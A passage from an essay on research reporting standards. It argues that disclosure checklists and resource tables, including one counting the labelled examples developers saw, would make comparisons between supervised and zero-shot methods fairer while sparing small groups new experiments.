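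*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) takes this doubt further, arguing that a checklist verifies what authors intend but not what they did, since someone who invented their results could fill it in just as easily. That is right about fraud, but a checklist can still remind an honest developer who forgets that 500 labels went into a prompt. Verifying every result would also take a lot of work. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues describe a special issue of a sociology journal whose editors worked for 13 months to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

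A checklist should work better if it asks for numbers instead of ticks. If the table lists 40 prompts tried and the released code contains 90, a reader can spot the conflict, whereas "yes, we described our search" is consistent with both numbers. The numbers also need to be in the paper. In one study that Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues cite, the data were not provided for 93% of 1,792 papers that promised them on request. This evidence doesn't show that checklists make comparisons fairer, because the studies measured what authors disclosed, and authors can fully disclose an unfair comparison.

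### A version that fits in one table

The eight rules would burden small groups most. A large company can pay for both five repeats of a fine-tuning run and a labelled dataset from a second source, while a doctoral student may have to choose between them. If reviewers required all eight, small groups would publish less or use only small models.

Disclosure alone could help researchers who start from scratch. Lao argues that when every method without labels is called "unsupervised", their work is compared with work built on enormous pretrained models and looks worse than it is. The disclosures Lao asks for fit in a six-row table, with one row for how much of the pretrained model the researchers adapted. Lao wants the table to be a short item, like a statement of computing resources, and not a new hurdle for publication.

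At minimum, a report comparing supervised and zero-shot methods should include a resource table like the one for ClearCheck and a claim that goes no further than the table supports. This requires records but no new experiments. Where the records are incomplete, an estimate is enough, as ACL Rolling Review already allows for computation. For labels, the safest estimate is the number of labelled examples the developers could see while making decisions. Reviewers should accept "unknown" and "one run" as answers, just as NeurIPS generally doesn't treat a "no" as grounds for rejection.

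A group with a little time left should first add a supervised baseline if its method is zero-shot, or a zero-shot baseline if its method is supervised, because this often needs no new labels. ClearCheck's developers, for example, could have fitted a regression to their 500 marked answers in an afternoon.
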